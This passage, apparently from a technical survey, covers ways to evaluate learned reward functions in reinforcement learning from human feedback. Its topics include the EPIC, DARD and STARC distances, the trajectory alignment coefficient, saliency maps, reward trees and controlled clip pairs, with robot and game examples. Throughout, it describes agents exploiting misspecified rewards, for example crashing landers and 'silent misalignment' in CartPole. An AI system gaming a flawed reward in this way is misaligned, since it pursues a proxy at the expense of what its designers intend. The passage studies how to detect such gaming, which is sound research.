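The usual test sets aside some preference labels and counts how many the reward model predicts correctly. But these labels come from the same raters as the training labels, so a reward model that has learned the raters' mistakes scores well for repeating them. The test clips also show the same range of behaviour as the training clips. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that a test set only shows whether a reward is accurate on the kind of data it contains, and that training a policy on the reward changes the data.

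Tien and colleagues also found a large gap between reward models' accuracy and the behaviour of policies trained on them in Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game. Policies trained on the true reward scored 179. A reward model fitted to 780 comparisons predicted 92.1% of the test labels, but policies trained on it scored −5,496. With 7,140 comparisons, accuracy was 93.7% and the score was −6,272. With 52,326, accuracy was 94.3% and the score was −747.

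Results from language models are mixed. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that accuracy on its test questions strongly predicts how well a reward model picks the best of several finished answers. But in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on the same benchmark correlated negatively with how much a language model improved when trained on the reward. Accuracy on prompts from the training set predicted that improvement better. Picking from finished answers probably optimises the reward less strongly than training does, because it produces no new behaviour.

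Designers can also train a policy on the learned reward and watch what it does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes two drawbacks of this method besides the computation it requires. Bad behavior may come from either the reward or the reinforcement learning, and a policy can behave well even when the reward is wrong. Suppose the user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A either way, so the mistake appears only when something blocks A and the agent chooses C instead of B.

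### EPIC, step by step

Gleave and colleagues propose EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), a distance for comparing two reward functions without training a policy. It requires a coverage distribution, which specifies how often each combination of situation, action and next situation occurs.

The first step removes any potential-based bonus, the kind of shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. Let $M(x)$ be the average reward for a random action from situation $x$ that leads to a random next situation, and let $\bar M$ be the average of $M$ over random situations. For a move from situation $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$, the adjusted reward is

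$$R_{\text{adj}} = R(s,a,s') + \gamma M(s') - M(s) - \gamma \bar M$$

Suppose someone adds a bonus of $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward. Apart from a constant, this lowers $M(s')$ by $\Phi(s')$ and $M(s)$ by $\Phi(s)$. The formula adds $\gamma M(s')$, so the first change cancels the bonus's $\gamma\Phi(s')$, and it subtracts $M(s)$, so the second cancels the $-\Phi(s)$. The last term removes the leftover constants.

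The second step calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over the coverage distribution, and the third converts it to a distance:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for a perfect correlation, 0.71 for rewards that are uncorrelated and 1 for exact opposites.

EPIC therefore ignores three differences between rewards: a potential-based bonus, a constant added to every step and multiplication by a positive number. None of them changes which policy is best in the continuing, discounted tasks that Gleave and colleagues consider. Counting them would also be awkward for rewards learned from comparisons, which have no natural zero. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) compare EPIC with a plain correlation, which skips the first step. In one of their tasks, the plain correlation put a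 shaped copy of the true reward 0.64 away from the original, while EPIC put the distance at 0.

### The distance between speed and speed minus strain

For the runner with hidden joint strain, the learned reward is $v$ and the intended one is $v - 0.2v^2$. Treat this as a one-step task in which the robot picks a speed and collects the reward. The first step then only subtracts each reward's average, which makes no difference to the correlation. If the coverage distribution spreads speeds evenly from 0 to $m$, the covariance of the two rewards is

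$$\frac{m^2}{12}\left(1 - \frac{m}{5}\right)$$

For $m = 2.5$ the covariance is 0.2604. The standard deviations are 0.7217 for the learned reward and 0.3727 for the intended one, so the correlation is $\rho = 0.2604/(0.7217 \times 0.3727)$, or about 0.968. The distance is then $\sqrt{0.032/2}$, or about 0.13. For $m = 5$ the covariance is zero.

| Speeds covered | Correlation | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
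| 0 to 2.5 | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| 0 to 5 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 0 to 10 | −0.89 | 0.97 |

The two rewards are the same in every row. Only the speeds at which the designers compare them have changed.

A few fast clips are enough to increase the EPIC distance sharply. If 95% of the speeds are spread evenly between 0 and 2.5 and 5% between 2.5 and 5, the correlation falls to 0.70 and the distance triples to 0.39. Judging by speed would still rank 95% of random pairs correctly, so accuracy would look good even if the test labels came from the intended reward. The EPIC distance changes more because it depends on the size of the reward gap between clips as well as on which clip ranks higher.

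### Distances on training data and on what the policy does

Tien and colleagues measured the EPIC distance between the learned reward and the true reward, both on the recordings used to fit the reward model and on the situations and actions that arose when they trained a policy with that model.

| Reward model | Distance on the training recordings | Distance on the policy's own data |
|---|---|---|
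| Fitted to noisy labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Fitted to error-free labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Some relevant inputs missing | 0.684 | 0.699 |
| All relevant inputs present | 0.165 | 0.309 |

With noisy labels, the learned reward looks closer to the true reward on the training recordings but further from it on the policy's data. These gaps are only about 0.03 and come from three runs, so the noise result alone is weak evidence. Comparing network sizes shows the same reversal, with a much larger change. The larger network's distance of 0.707 means its reward had almost no correlation with the true reward in the situations that training produced, as with the runner at speeds from 0 to 5.

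The reward model with missing inputs is an exception, because its distance from the intended reward was already large on the training recordings. Designers could have rejected it without training a policy. Even on familiar data, EPIC can therefore detect a reward that lacks necessary information, but it will not detect one that matches the intended reward only on that data.

Gleave and colleagues built a reward whose error the distance can miss. In a maze, their "Mirage" reward matches the true one except near a spot on the far side of a wall, where it is higher than at the real goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 when measured on random actions and 0.00005 on expert actions, because neither often reached the spot. A mixture of random and expert actions got around the wall and then strayed from the goal, and the distance rose to 0.397. On random or expert actions alone, Mirage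 measured closer to the true reward than a reward learned from preferences that trained a nearly expert policy. Policies trained on Mirage did about as badly as those trained on the worst rewards in the comparison.

The same condition appears in their guarantee. Let $\pi_R$ be the best policy for the true reward $R$ and $\hat\pi$ the best one for the learned reward. The true reward lost by using $\hat\pi$ is at most

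$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

where $\lVert R\rVert_2$ measures the size of the true reward. The number $K$ must be large enough that every move either policy makes appears in the coverage distribution at least $1/K$ times as often as the policy makes it. If the coverage stops at a speed of 2.5 and the learned reward's best policy runs at 5, no such number exists and the guarantee doesn't apply. The bound is also loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the distance is multiplied by at least 1,600 times the size of the reward, so only a tiny distance guarantees much.

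When consulting the true reward repeatedly is impractical, Gleave and colleagues suggest a stand-in, such as a reward model fitted to a very large set of human data. If the stand-in is within $\epsilon$ of the true reward, a learned reward's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the stand-in plus $\epsilon$. This bound can be calculated only if $\epsilon$ is known. If the raters behind the stand-in judged the runner by speed, a new reward that also measures speed is at distance 0 from the stand-in, even though the stand-in's distance from the true reward, $\epsilon$, is 0.71 over speeds from 0 to 5.

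### Leaving out impossible moves

EPIC's first step pairs each situation with random next ones, including many that could never follow it. For the runner, this could mean scoring a jump from standing still to full speed within one time step. A hand-written reward usually returns a sensible number for such a jump, but a learned reward has had no examples of one to learn from. Wulfe and colleagues compare these impossible jumps to a home robot teleporting across a room.

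Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses a model of how the environment behaves to choose more realistic moves:

$$R_{\text{adj}} = R(s,a,s') + \gamma M_T(s') - M_T(s) - \gamma N_T(s,s')$$

Here $M_T(x)$ is the average reward for a random action from $x$, counting only next situations that can follow $x$. $N_T(s,s')$ is the average reward for a move from a situation that can follow $s$ to one that can follow $s'$. Only $N_T$ can still include impossible moves, because the second situation may not be reachable from the first, but the two are at least close together. The correlation and the conversion to a distance are the same as in EPIC.

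In Reacher, a task with a two-jointed arm, Wulfe and colleagues compared a reward fitted directly to reward values with one fitted to synthetic preference labels. Policies trained on the directly fitted reward scored 82.3, about as much as with the true reward, while those trained on the preference-based reward scored 32.8. On data collected with random actions, EPIC placed the preference-based reward slightly closer to the true one (0.165, against 0.182 for the directly fitted reward). DARD ranked the two correctly (0.064 against 0.050), but such a small gap gives little indication of how much worse the policy would be.

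DARD assumes that the robot will work in an environment that behaves like the model. It also does poorly where neighbouring moves all earn nearly the same reward, because small errors in the learned reward then dominate the comparison. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of robots with short time steps and smooth rewards, such as minus the distance to a goal. Many tasks in this field fit that description.

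### Guarantees about regret

A designer mostly wants to know how much true reward a mistaken reward could cost. Skalse and colleagues call this loss regret. It applies to a choice between whole policies, unlike the regret of a clip in the work of Knox and colleagues. Their STARC distances (Standardised Reward Comparison) also begin by removing differences that don't matter, for instance with

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\left[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\right]$$

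where $V^\pi(s)$ is the total reward that some fixed policy $\pi$ can expect from $s$, and $\mathbb{E}_{S'}$ is the average over the situations $S'$ that can really follow, weighted by their probability. This removes potential-based bonuses. It also removes differences in how a reward is divided among the possible results of an action, as long as the average is the same. The method then divides each reward by its size and measures how far apart the results are.

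Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's expected true reward, and suppose the learned reward rates policy $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$. Skalse and colleagues prove that switching from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ costs at most

$$J(\pi_1) - J(\pi_2) \;\le\; U\,\left(\max_\pi J(\pi) - \min_\pi J(\pi)\right)\, d$$

where $d$ is the STARC distance and $U$ is a constant for the environment. They also prove a matching lower bound: for any two rewards, some such switch costs at least a fixed multiple of $d$. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss.

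EPIC's bound measures the loss relative to the size of the reward rather than the range of totals that policies can achieve. If every policy earns between 100 and 101, a loss of 1 is the largest possible, but it is small relative to the size of the reward. EPIC can also assign a nonzero distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically.

In 49,152 comparisons of random rewards in small artificial environments, the distance correlated with regret at 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable version of STARC. The proofs cover only environments with finitely many situations and actions, so for most robots designers have to estimate the distance from samples. Skalse and colleagues did this in Reacher and estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy, although the real distance is 0. They still got the expected order, with a reward for a second,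 false target at 1.26, a random reward at 1.38 and the reversed true reward at 1.71. Designers can use estimates like these to rank candidate rewards, but not to show that one is safe.

Skalse and colleagues say their distances take little computation. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, disagree, because estimating $V^\pi$ can take about as much work as learning a policy. Their distance, SRRD, keeps EPIC's general approach but adds further averages to the first step, so that it works better when the recordings contain few of the possible moves. A 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 combinations of start and end, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. Still, no calculation can recover what the learned reward would assign at speeds that nobody recorded.

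### Comparing a reward with a person's ranking

Outside simulation there is usually no true reward, though there may be a person whose judgment the designers trust. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, compare a reward with that person's ranking of behaviours. For each pair that the person has compared, they check which behaviour earns the higher total under the reward. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is

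$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs on which the reward and the person agree, $Q$ the number on which they disagree, and $X_0$ and $Y_0$ the numbers that only the reward or only the person calls a tie. The result runs from −1 to 1.

In their example, a car's reward is 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. Driving with a 10% risk of a crash is worth 4 on average, more than staying parked. Most people would presumably rather leave the car parked. The reward's ranking of these four options differs from theirs on one of the six pairs, so the coefficient is $(5-1)/6$, or 0.67.

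Without ties, the coefficient is twice the accuracy minus 1. For example, *Position* (2026), a paper on reward models for robots, reports that these models put between 52% and 62% of pairs in the human order on tasks with tools, which corresponds to a coefficient between 0.04 and 0.24. Because one measure can be calculated from the other, any advantage the coefficient has over ordinary held-out accuracy comes mainly from the choice of behaviours. Muslimani and colleagues recommend behaviours that differ greatly from one another, such as those of agents partly trained on different rewards. In their small grid world, scores from 12 behaviours correlated highly with scores from 1,200.

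In one study, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions. They picked the one that trained the better policy 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it. However, the "expert" ranking came from the task's own performance measure, so it could not reflect the blind spots of human raters.

In a follow-up by Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, one of the researchers compared 148 pairs of Lunar Lander clips, and 11 practitioners adjusted the eight weights of a reward function to match those comparisons. Agents landed on the pad in 63% of attempts when the practitioners could see the coefficient and in 20% when they could not. With only five or six people in each group, the size of this gain is very uncertain. The game's standard reward, which nobody had fitted to these comparisons,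 led to success every time.

The coefficient can't reveal a flaw in the reward that the person doing the ranking doesn't notice. Suppose the learned reward is speed, and two people rank clips of the runner at speeds of 1, 2.5, 5 and 6. Someone who judges by speed agrees with the reward on all six pairs, which gives a score of 1. Someone who knows about the strain ranks the speeds 2.5, 1, 5, 6 from best to worst and agrees with the reward only that 2.5 is better than 1, which gives −0.67. Adding faster clips helps only if the person can tell what is wrong with them. Muslimani and colleagues warn that the measure can mislead designers if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes.

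The 2026 paper also turns the coefficient into Soft-TAC, a loss for training reward models. It proves that wrong labels don't change which reward is best, even if raters mislabel some pairs more often than others, as long as the error rate is below one half on every pair. The proof therefore doesn't cover a rater who always picks the faster runner. Soft-TAC also learns little from labels that strongly contradict the reward model's current predictions. Like RIME's filter, it could therefore suppress labels from the few raters who know about the strain if most of the others judge by speed.

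## Finding out what a learned reward responds to when the intended one is unknown

Most designers have no true reward to compare with the learned one, so they cannot calculate EPIC or a similar distance. They can still find out which features the learned reward responds to and judge whether those features should matter. The easiest methods need only the reward model, the labels and some recordings. Others need new clips and new answers from raters, and the most demanding need a trained robot.

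### Saliency maps

A saliency map shows how strongly each input affects a network's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which is how fast the reward changes when one input rises slightly and the others stay the same. For the runner with hidden joint strain, the gradients with respect to speed are

$$\frac{d}{dv}\,v = 1 \qquad\qquad \frac{d}{dv}\left(v - 0.2\,v^2\right) = 1 - 0.4\,v$$

The gradient of the intended reward with respect to speed reaches zero at a speed of 2.5 and is negative above it, while that of the learned reward stays at 1. A map with a constant positive gradient for speed and a zero gradient for torque would therefore show that nothing in the learned reward limits speed, but the designer would still have to know that something should limit it.

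In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) applied such maps to reward models that they had fitted directly to true rewards. In one grid world, an agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal block in one of two corners. The reward model received images from before and after each move, but the gradients showed that it mostly ignored the first. The researchers guessed that it gave a reward whenever no goal block was visible, since the agent covers the block on arrival. They tested this with handmade images. When they removed the block altogether, the model gave a reward close to 1, although the agent had not reached a goal.

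In one study of Atari games, researchers blurred one part of the screen at a time and recorded how much the learned reward changed. In Breakout, the position of the ball usually mattered most. In Seaquest, it was the score display, which changes at the same moment as the game's reward.

A feature can greatly affect the reward but have little effect on behaviour. When the grid world contained two goals, the learned reward differed greatly from the true one, yet policies trained on either did almost equally well. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, address this by converting a learned reward into a simpler but equivalent one, which was often much easier to understand when they plotted it.

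An input can also matter more than its small gradient suggests. For the spinning Reacher arm, Tien and colleagues' map showed only a slight positive gradient for joint speed. They recognised its importance by also plotting how widely each input varied while the trained policy ran. In the invented formula used earlier for this arm, the gradient for distance is 20 times as large as the one for speed, but a fast spin still adds more reward than missing the target takes away. Designers therefore have to consider a gradient together with the range its input will cover, which they may not know until they have trained a policy.

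In Feeding, the gradient for the spoon's position kept the same sign even after the spoon passed the mouth, when it should have reversed. These maps were readable because each input had a name. When a reward model takes video as input, a map may highlight the robot's legs whether the model rewards speed or posture.

### Reward trees

Designers can also replace the neural network with a reward tree, a series of yes-or-no questions such as whether the speed is at least 4. Each path ends in a leaf with a fixed reward. A speed cue would appear as a question about speed with a higher reward on the faster side, and a posture cue as a question about body height.

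Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, first use comparisons between recordings to estimate a score for each one, and spread that score evenly over the recording's time steps. They then build a tree of questions that separate high-scoring steps from low-scoring ones. In one experiment, 62 people compared recordings from four simulated tasks. Two of the resulting trees trained agents that were nearly as good as agents trained with a program's labels.

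In a third task, a car had to drive to a goal but sometimes made no attempt to reach it. The tree showed why, since it rewarded being near the goal but also penalised leaving a narrow corridor straight ahead of the starting point. The car always started facing right, and in most successful recordings the goal was on that side, so the car had usually driven straight ahead when it succeeded.

None of the trees fitted to human answers used the agent's actions. One would expect this if raters can't see quantities such as torque, but Bewley and Lecue are wary of generalising from it. A small tree might leave out a small penalty on actions even if raters could see such quantities.

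Trees also let researchers trace a rule back to particular labels. In *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022), a program compared flights by a simulated aircraft that had to chase another one. The best tree had 17 leaves, and its rewards correlated with the true ones at 0.90. It gave a low reward below an altitude of 50, and the researchers found 49 comparisons that directly supported this rule. But it had not learned that the ideal distance from the other aircraft was 20, and the shortest distance in any of its questions was 43.3. Designers of a walking robot could look up the clips behind a rule that favours speed and check whether the faster robots had also done the job better.

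Across three aircraft tasks, agents performed worse when the learned reward was a tree of readable rules than when it was a neural network. An agent trained on the true reward outperforms a random agent, and the typical agent trained on a tree lost between 4% and 12% of that advantage. The typical agent trained on a neural network's reward lost at most about 1%.

Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, extended the method to images. In the shooting game Beam Rider, their tree gave no reward for the yellow flash that marks a destroyed enemy, apparently because the screen also flashes yellow when the player loses a life. Agents trained on this reward moved to one end of the screen and never fired. A neural network fitted to the same comparisons produced the same behaviour, but only with the tree could the researchers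 see the fault before training. To read the tree, they had to look at example images for each question, and they found deeper trees hard to interpret.

### Counterfactual trajectories

A designer can also learn about a reward by comparing what the agent did with what it might have done. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) take part of a recording and generate an alternative that starts from the same moment but in which the agent acts differently. The designer sees both versions with their average rewards. If the agent runs faster in the alternative and earns more, the designer may suspect that the reward responds to speed.

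A search program looks for alternatives that meet six criteria. Each one should stay close to the original behaviour but receive a very different reward. It should also add something to earlier examples, start at a moment when the choice of action matters, show behaviour the agent might plausibly produce, and be short.

To test whether such examples are informative, the researchers used a neural network in place of a person. The network learned from 800 pairs, described by 46 hand-made features such as the average distance from an object, and then predicted the rewards of new examples. Its predictions correlated with the actual rewards at 0.60 or less, so they explained about a third of the variation at best. The examples were most informative when the search heavily weighted large differences in reward.

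That result comes from one grid world, with a reward learned from demonstrations and no human participants. The method could also mislead a designer looking for a speed cue. A robot that runs faster usually changes its posture and torque as well, so one example doesn't show which of these changes affected the reward. A search for large differences in reward may also miss a feature with a small weight, such as joint speed in Reacher.

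### Features that predict the labels

The labels contain evidence about what raters rewarded. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) recover it from comparisons of written answers. They first use a sparse autoencoder to find features on which the two answers in a pair tend to differ. This network describes each pair with a few active features from a longer list. A language model then gives each feature a name, such as "uses emojis". Finally, they use a regression to estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant.

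They distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those raters express. If both answers in every pair are equally formal, the labels can't show whether raters like formality. Similarly, clips in which every robot uses about the same torque can't show what raters think of torque.

Across seven datasets, a few features per pair achieved about two thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. On LMArena, where people vote between chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and the winning answer was often toxic. Reversing 1,000 of the labels most affected by refusal raised a reward model's accuracy on safety questions from 8.9% to 46.2%.

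These correlations don't establish why raters chose as they did. In another dataset, answers that mentioned sustainability did badly, apparently because the topic was irrelevant to the questions. A reward model can learn such a pattern whatever its cause.

All seven datasets contain text, and there seem to be no published applications of the method to robot or game clips. A simpler version would suit robots, because designers often have measurements for each clip and don't need a network to discover features. They could fit

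$$\log\frac{P(1 \succ 2)}{P(2 \succ 1)} = \beta_v\,\Delta v + \beta_h\,\Delta h + \beta_\tau\,\Delta\tau + \beta_s\,\Delta s$$

where the differences between the clips are in speed, body height, torque and task success. A large $\beta_v$ with a $\beta_\tau$ near zero would suggest that raters reward speed and overlook torque. But if the faster robot nearly always succeeds, the regression can't separate $\beta_v$ from $\beta_s$.

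Related work on robots either starts from a list of features or learns the features. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) detects which features a person's teaching has left undetermined and targets them with new comparisons. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (Dennler, 2025) learned features from the way 25 people explored possible signals for a small robot. These features worked better than ones learned without human input when 42 other people expressed preferences.

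*GIFT* (2026) gives a language model a robot arm's default movements and the ones a person preferred, and asks it for the person's motives and the matching features. One example motive in the paper is keeping food away from sharp tools. Because the language model is asked for the underlying intent, it may propose a sensible motive even when the person chose based on a superficial cue.

People can also give their reasons directly. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) has them compare videos of two robot policies without knowing which is which and explain each choice in writing, and it found that requiring an explanation made the answers more accurate. It would be easy to count how often the explanations mention speed, but they may leave this cue out, because people who substitute an easier question for a hard one usually don't notice.

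### Controlled pairs

Ordinary clips rarely separate a cue from the result it usually accompanies, so researchers have begun to build pairs of clips that do. The test set for the survey by Liang and colleagues pairs a robot that earns credit with one that shows the same cue without earning it, such as a robot that makes wiping movements with an empty gripper. The correct answer is a ranking of the two, or a refusal to judge if the camera doesn't show enough. *RoboValue* (2026) includes robots that correct a mistake and robots that try but fail. It also includes robots that complete the same subtasks in different valid orders, a difference that shouldn't matter.

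*CriticHack* (2026) tested ROBOMETER, the general-purpose reward model described earlier, by changing the instruction while keeping the video the same. Robots had to open the middle drawer of three, but some opened the top one. ROBOMETER gave an average score of 0.68 to the robots that opened the middle drawer and 0.62 to those that opened the top one. When the researchers changed the instruction to name the top drawer, the average rose to 0.75 for the robots that had opened the middle drawer and fell to 0.60 for those that had opened the top one. With an unrelated instruction, every score fell sharply. ROBOMETER therefore responded to the kind of task but not to which drawer the instruction named.

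There is some evidence that such tests predict behaviour. In simulated robot-arm tasks, Hwang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between a reward model's accuracy on pairs unlike its training data and the success of policies trained with that model.

This proposed design tests raters and reward models on the same pairs of clips. It uses four kinds of clip, in which a robot succeeds or fails at its task and moves fast or slowly.

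| Comparison | What differs | Choice if only the result counts | Choice if only speed counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast success, slow success | Speed | Even split | Fast success |
| Fast failure, slow failure | Speed | Even split | Fast failure |
| Fast success, fast failure | Result | Fast success | Even split |
| Slow success, slow failure | Result | Slow success | Even split |
| Slow success, fast failure | Both, in conflict | Slow success | Fast failure |
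| Fast success, slow failure | Both, in agreement | Fast success | Fast success |

The last comparison can't distinguish the two kinds of judge, yet pairs like it may make up most of an ordinary test set. The most informative comparison is between a fast failure and a slow success. Choosing the faster of two successful robots may be reasonable, but choosing the fast failure is a mistake unless the designers value speed above completing the task.

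Most raters will probably use both features. Suppose they pick the faster clip 73% of the time when the results are equal, and the successful one 88% of the time when the speeds are equal. Under the Bradley-Terry model, speed adds 1 point to a clip's score and success adds 2. A slow success therefore scores 1 point more than a fast failure, and raters should choose it 73% of the time. If they choose it much less often, speed matters more when the two features conflict than the separate comparisons suggest.

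With 100 independent answers for each comparison, the standard error of each percentage is at most 5 points. At 3 to 5 seconds per answer, all 600 would take less than an hour of human time. The clips should come from many scenes, and ordinary pairs should be mixed in so that raters don't guess the purpose.

The designers would then run the same pairs through the reward model. If the raters prefer fast failures and the model also scores them higher, the model has probably learned the raters' cue. If only the model scores them higher, it has misidentified the reward. The re-rating test described earlier also separates these cases, but it needs a trained policy. To test for a posture cue, the designers would vary posture instead of speed.

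If raters split evenly between a success and a failure at the same speed, they may not see the result, or they may not care about it. Asking them separately which robot succeeded would help to tell which. For the runner, raters would split evenly between clips with the same speed but different joint strain.

Changing only one feature is hard. A robot that follows the same path faster needs different torques, which matters if the reward model receives them as inputs. Speeding up the video leaves the torques unchanged but makes falling objects look unnatural, and a reward model may respond to that instead of the speed. The test also covers only the cues that somebody thought to vary, so saliency maps, trees and regressions are useful for suggesting which cues to test.

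### Training a policy and measuring what it does

Training a policy on the learned reward can expose faults that nobody suspected, if the designers check the policy's behavior with measurements the raters never saw. Torque readings can show strain, and a contact sensor can show whether a gripper is touching the object. A second camera can show that a hand is only blocking the first camera's view. A longer recording may show a fall or an agent going back and forth in a reward pit.

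If the predicted reward keeps rising while an independent measure gets worse, as happened with the frozen reward models in Atari, the learned reward may be misspecified. When the runner speeds up from 2.5 to 5, its predicted reward doubles and its strain quadruples. But strain also rises between speeds of 1 and 2.5, where running faster is still worthwhile. A worsening measure is therefore a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the reward is wrong, and designers should decide before training how much strain they will accept.

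Bewley and Lecue saw this pattern with a human rater in Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game. One person compared recordings while the agent trained, and the researchers stopped updating the reward after 100 attempts. The agent soon scored highly on the learned reward, then gradually did worse on the true one. The tree gave a high reward for being close to the ground at any speed, so the agent crashed. Measuring the agent's vertical speed would have revealed the problem without a true reward. When the researchers spread the same number of labels over more of the training, the tree learned to penalise fast descents and the landings became softer.

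Designers can also measure how far the policy's behavior has moved from the recordings used to train the reward model. Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the two apart and used its output to estimate the divergence between them. In the Feeding task, the divergence was 4.7 when the reward model had all the relevant inputs and 45.7 when it had no information about the food. A large divergence shows that the reward model is scoring situations unlike those in its training data, but a policy that had found a new and better way to do the task could also produce one.

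A policy can pass all these checks even though its learned reward is wrong. Kalra and Brown call this "silent misalignment" and demonstrate it in CartPole, where the cart must balance a pole and stay on its track. In the recordings, the pole usually fell long before the cart reached the edge, so the learned reward tree had a rule for the pole's angle but none that kept the cart on the track. Agents trained on one version of the tree scored the maximum of 200 from the usual starting position but 8 when they started near the edge, where agents trained on the true reward scored 172. Tests should therefore include starting conditions that were rare in the recordings.

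Some goals are also hard to measure. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a program can compute the distance to an object from positions but needs other evidence to judge cleanliness. The survey recommends independent checks on the outcomes of learned rewards.

### Disagreement among reward models

Designers can fit several reward models to the same labels and look for clips on which they disagree, as Christiano and colleagues did to choose pairs for raters. Write the reward that model $k$ gives to clip $x$ as

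$$R_k(x) = h(x) + e_k(x)$$

where $h$ is the raters' rule and $e_k$ is that model's own error. Disagreement comes only from differences between the errors $e_k$. The gap between $h$ and the intended reward is the same for every model, so it cancels out.

If raters have compared the runner only at speeds up to 2.5, the models may extrapolate differently and disagree about a speed of 5, which is a useful sign that the labels don't determine the reward there. Once raters who judge by speed have compared faster clips, five models might nearly agree on a reward at that speed, all between 4.9 and 5.1, although the intended reward is 0. The models can also agree because they share an error that doesn't come from the raters, as they probably would about the spinning arm.

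Fitting a separate model to each rater's labels would make disagreement more informative. If one rater knows about the strain and the others don't, that rater's model will score fast clips differently. Movva and colleagues did something similar for text, estimating each feature's effect separately for each rater. Raters generally preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% had the opposite preference, which a single reward model would have hidden. This works only if raters differ, so it can't reveal a cue that misleads all of them equally.

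## Changing what raters see, what they are asked and what they know

Designers who find that a learned reward favours a visible cue can change the video, the question, the raters' training or the reward itself. The right change depends on why the reward favours the cue. If the video doesn't show strain, a better question won't help raters judge it. A strain gauge on the screen would help in that case, but not when raters already see enough and answer an easier question than the one they were asked.

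### More cameras and longer clips

When a gripper blocks the view of its own work, another camera can be added. The best evidence that this helps comes from AI raters. Liang and colleagues measured how well AI raters told steps forward from setbacks, on a scale where 1 is perfect. All five raters that took each camera's view as a separate input improved when they received the extra views. Robo-Dopamine-GRM-3B's score rose from 0.38 to 0.48, and SOLE-R1's from 0.51 to 0.55. These five also did better with a poor main view plus two others than with a good view alone. But Flora-Rewarder, which received the views tiled in one picture, got slightly worse. People who have to watch several small pictures at once might also benefit less.

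There seems to be no published comparison of the preference labels people give the same robot clips when they see them from different angles. The closest case is still OpenAI's white lines in the grasping scene. Studies with people have measured other things. In *VISTA* (2026), 21 participants compared camera placements for qualities such as smooth motion and an unblocked view. *Best Viewpoints for External Robots or Sensors Assisting Other Robots* (2020) measured how well 31 people performed simulated robot tasks from 30 viewpoints, counting errors such as collisions.

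Designers need only suspect that something is out of view to add extra cameras. The cameras also make continued labelling during training more useful, because raters can correct only the faults they see.

*SP3O* (2026) describes a trade-off in choosing clip length. With longer clips, a rater's mistakes about what happens after the clip count for less, but the rater can compare fewer pairs in the same number of time steps. A rater who watches $N$ steps can compare only $N/(2L)$ pairs of $L$-step clips, so 6,000 steps allow 120 pairs of 25-step clips or 30 pairs of 100-step clips. If each step matters 0.99 times as much as the one before, a mistake about what happens after the clip has 78% of its full weight with 25-step clips and 37% with 100-step clips. When Knox and colleagues varied clip length from 1 to 20 steps in a simulation, the benefit of longer clips ranged from large to none, depending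 on the condition.

### Making force visible

An overlay makes a hidden quantity visible in the picture. In *CoRI* (2025), lines along a robot's planned path change from cyan to magenta as force increases, and brighter dots mark higher speeds. The system draws this overlay for an AI model, but a person could read it too.

Simulators and arms with torque sensors already supply the numbers for such a display. Otherwise, software has to estimate them. *Robot Learning with Visual Predicted Force* (2026) estimates force from how much the gripper visibly deforms. *TouchAnnotator* (2026) estimates contact from ordinary video, but its maps show relative sensor responses rather than calibrated forces. The maps also become less reliable when the picture blurs or something blocks the view for long, so estimates from video can fail in the same clips that are hard for raters to judge.

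People use numbers shown on a screen. In one experiment in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, the researchers showed 39 participants each clip's partial return and 43 others its regret, while a control group of 42 saw neither. Nobody told the participants to use the numbers, but their answers agreed significantly more with whichever measure they saw.

An overlay is also a new cue, and raters may give it too much weight. In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) ran 21 experiments in which more than 23,000 people made choices with numbers for only some of the relevant qualities. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Numbers Drive Behavioral Decision-making* reports that people consistently gave more weight to qualities shown as numbers than to those shown as star ratings, bar charts or verbal descriptions. A torque figure beside a video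 could likewise lead raters to give too little weight to smoothness or care. A coloured bar may be safer than a number, though nobody seems to have tested this with robot clips.

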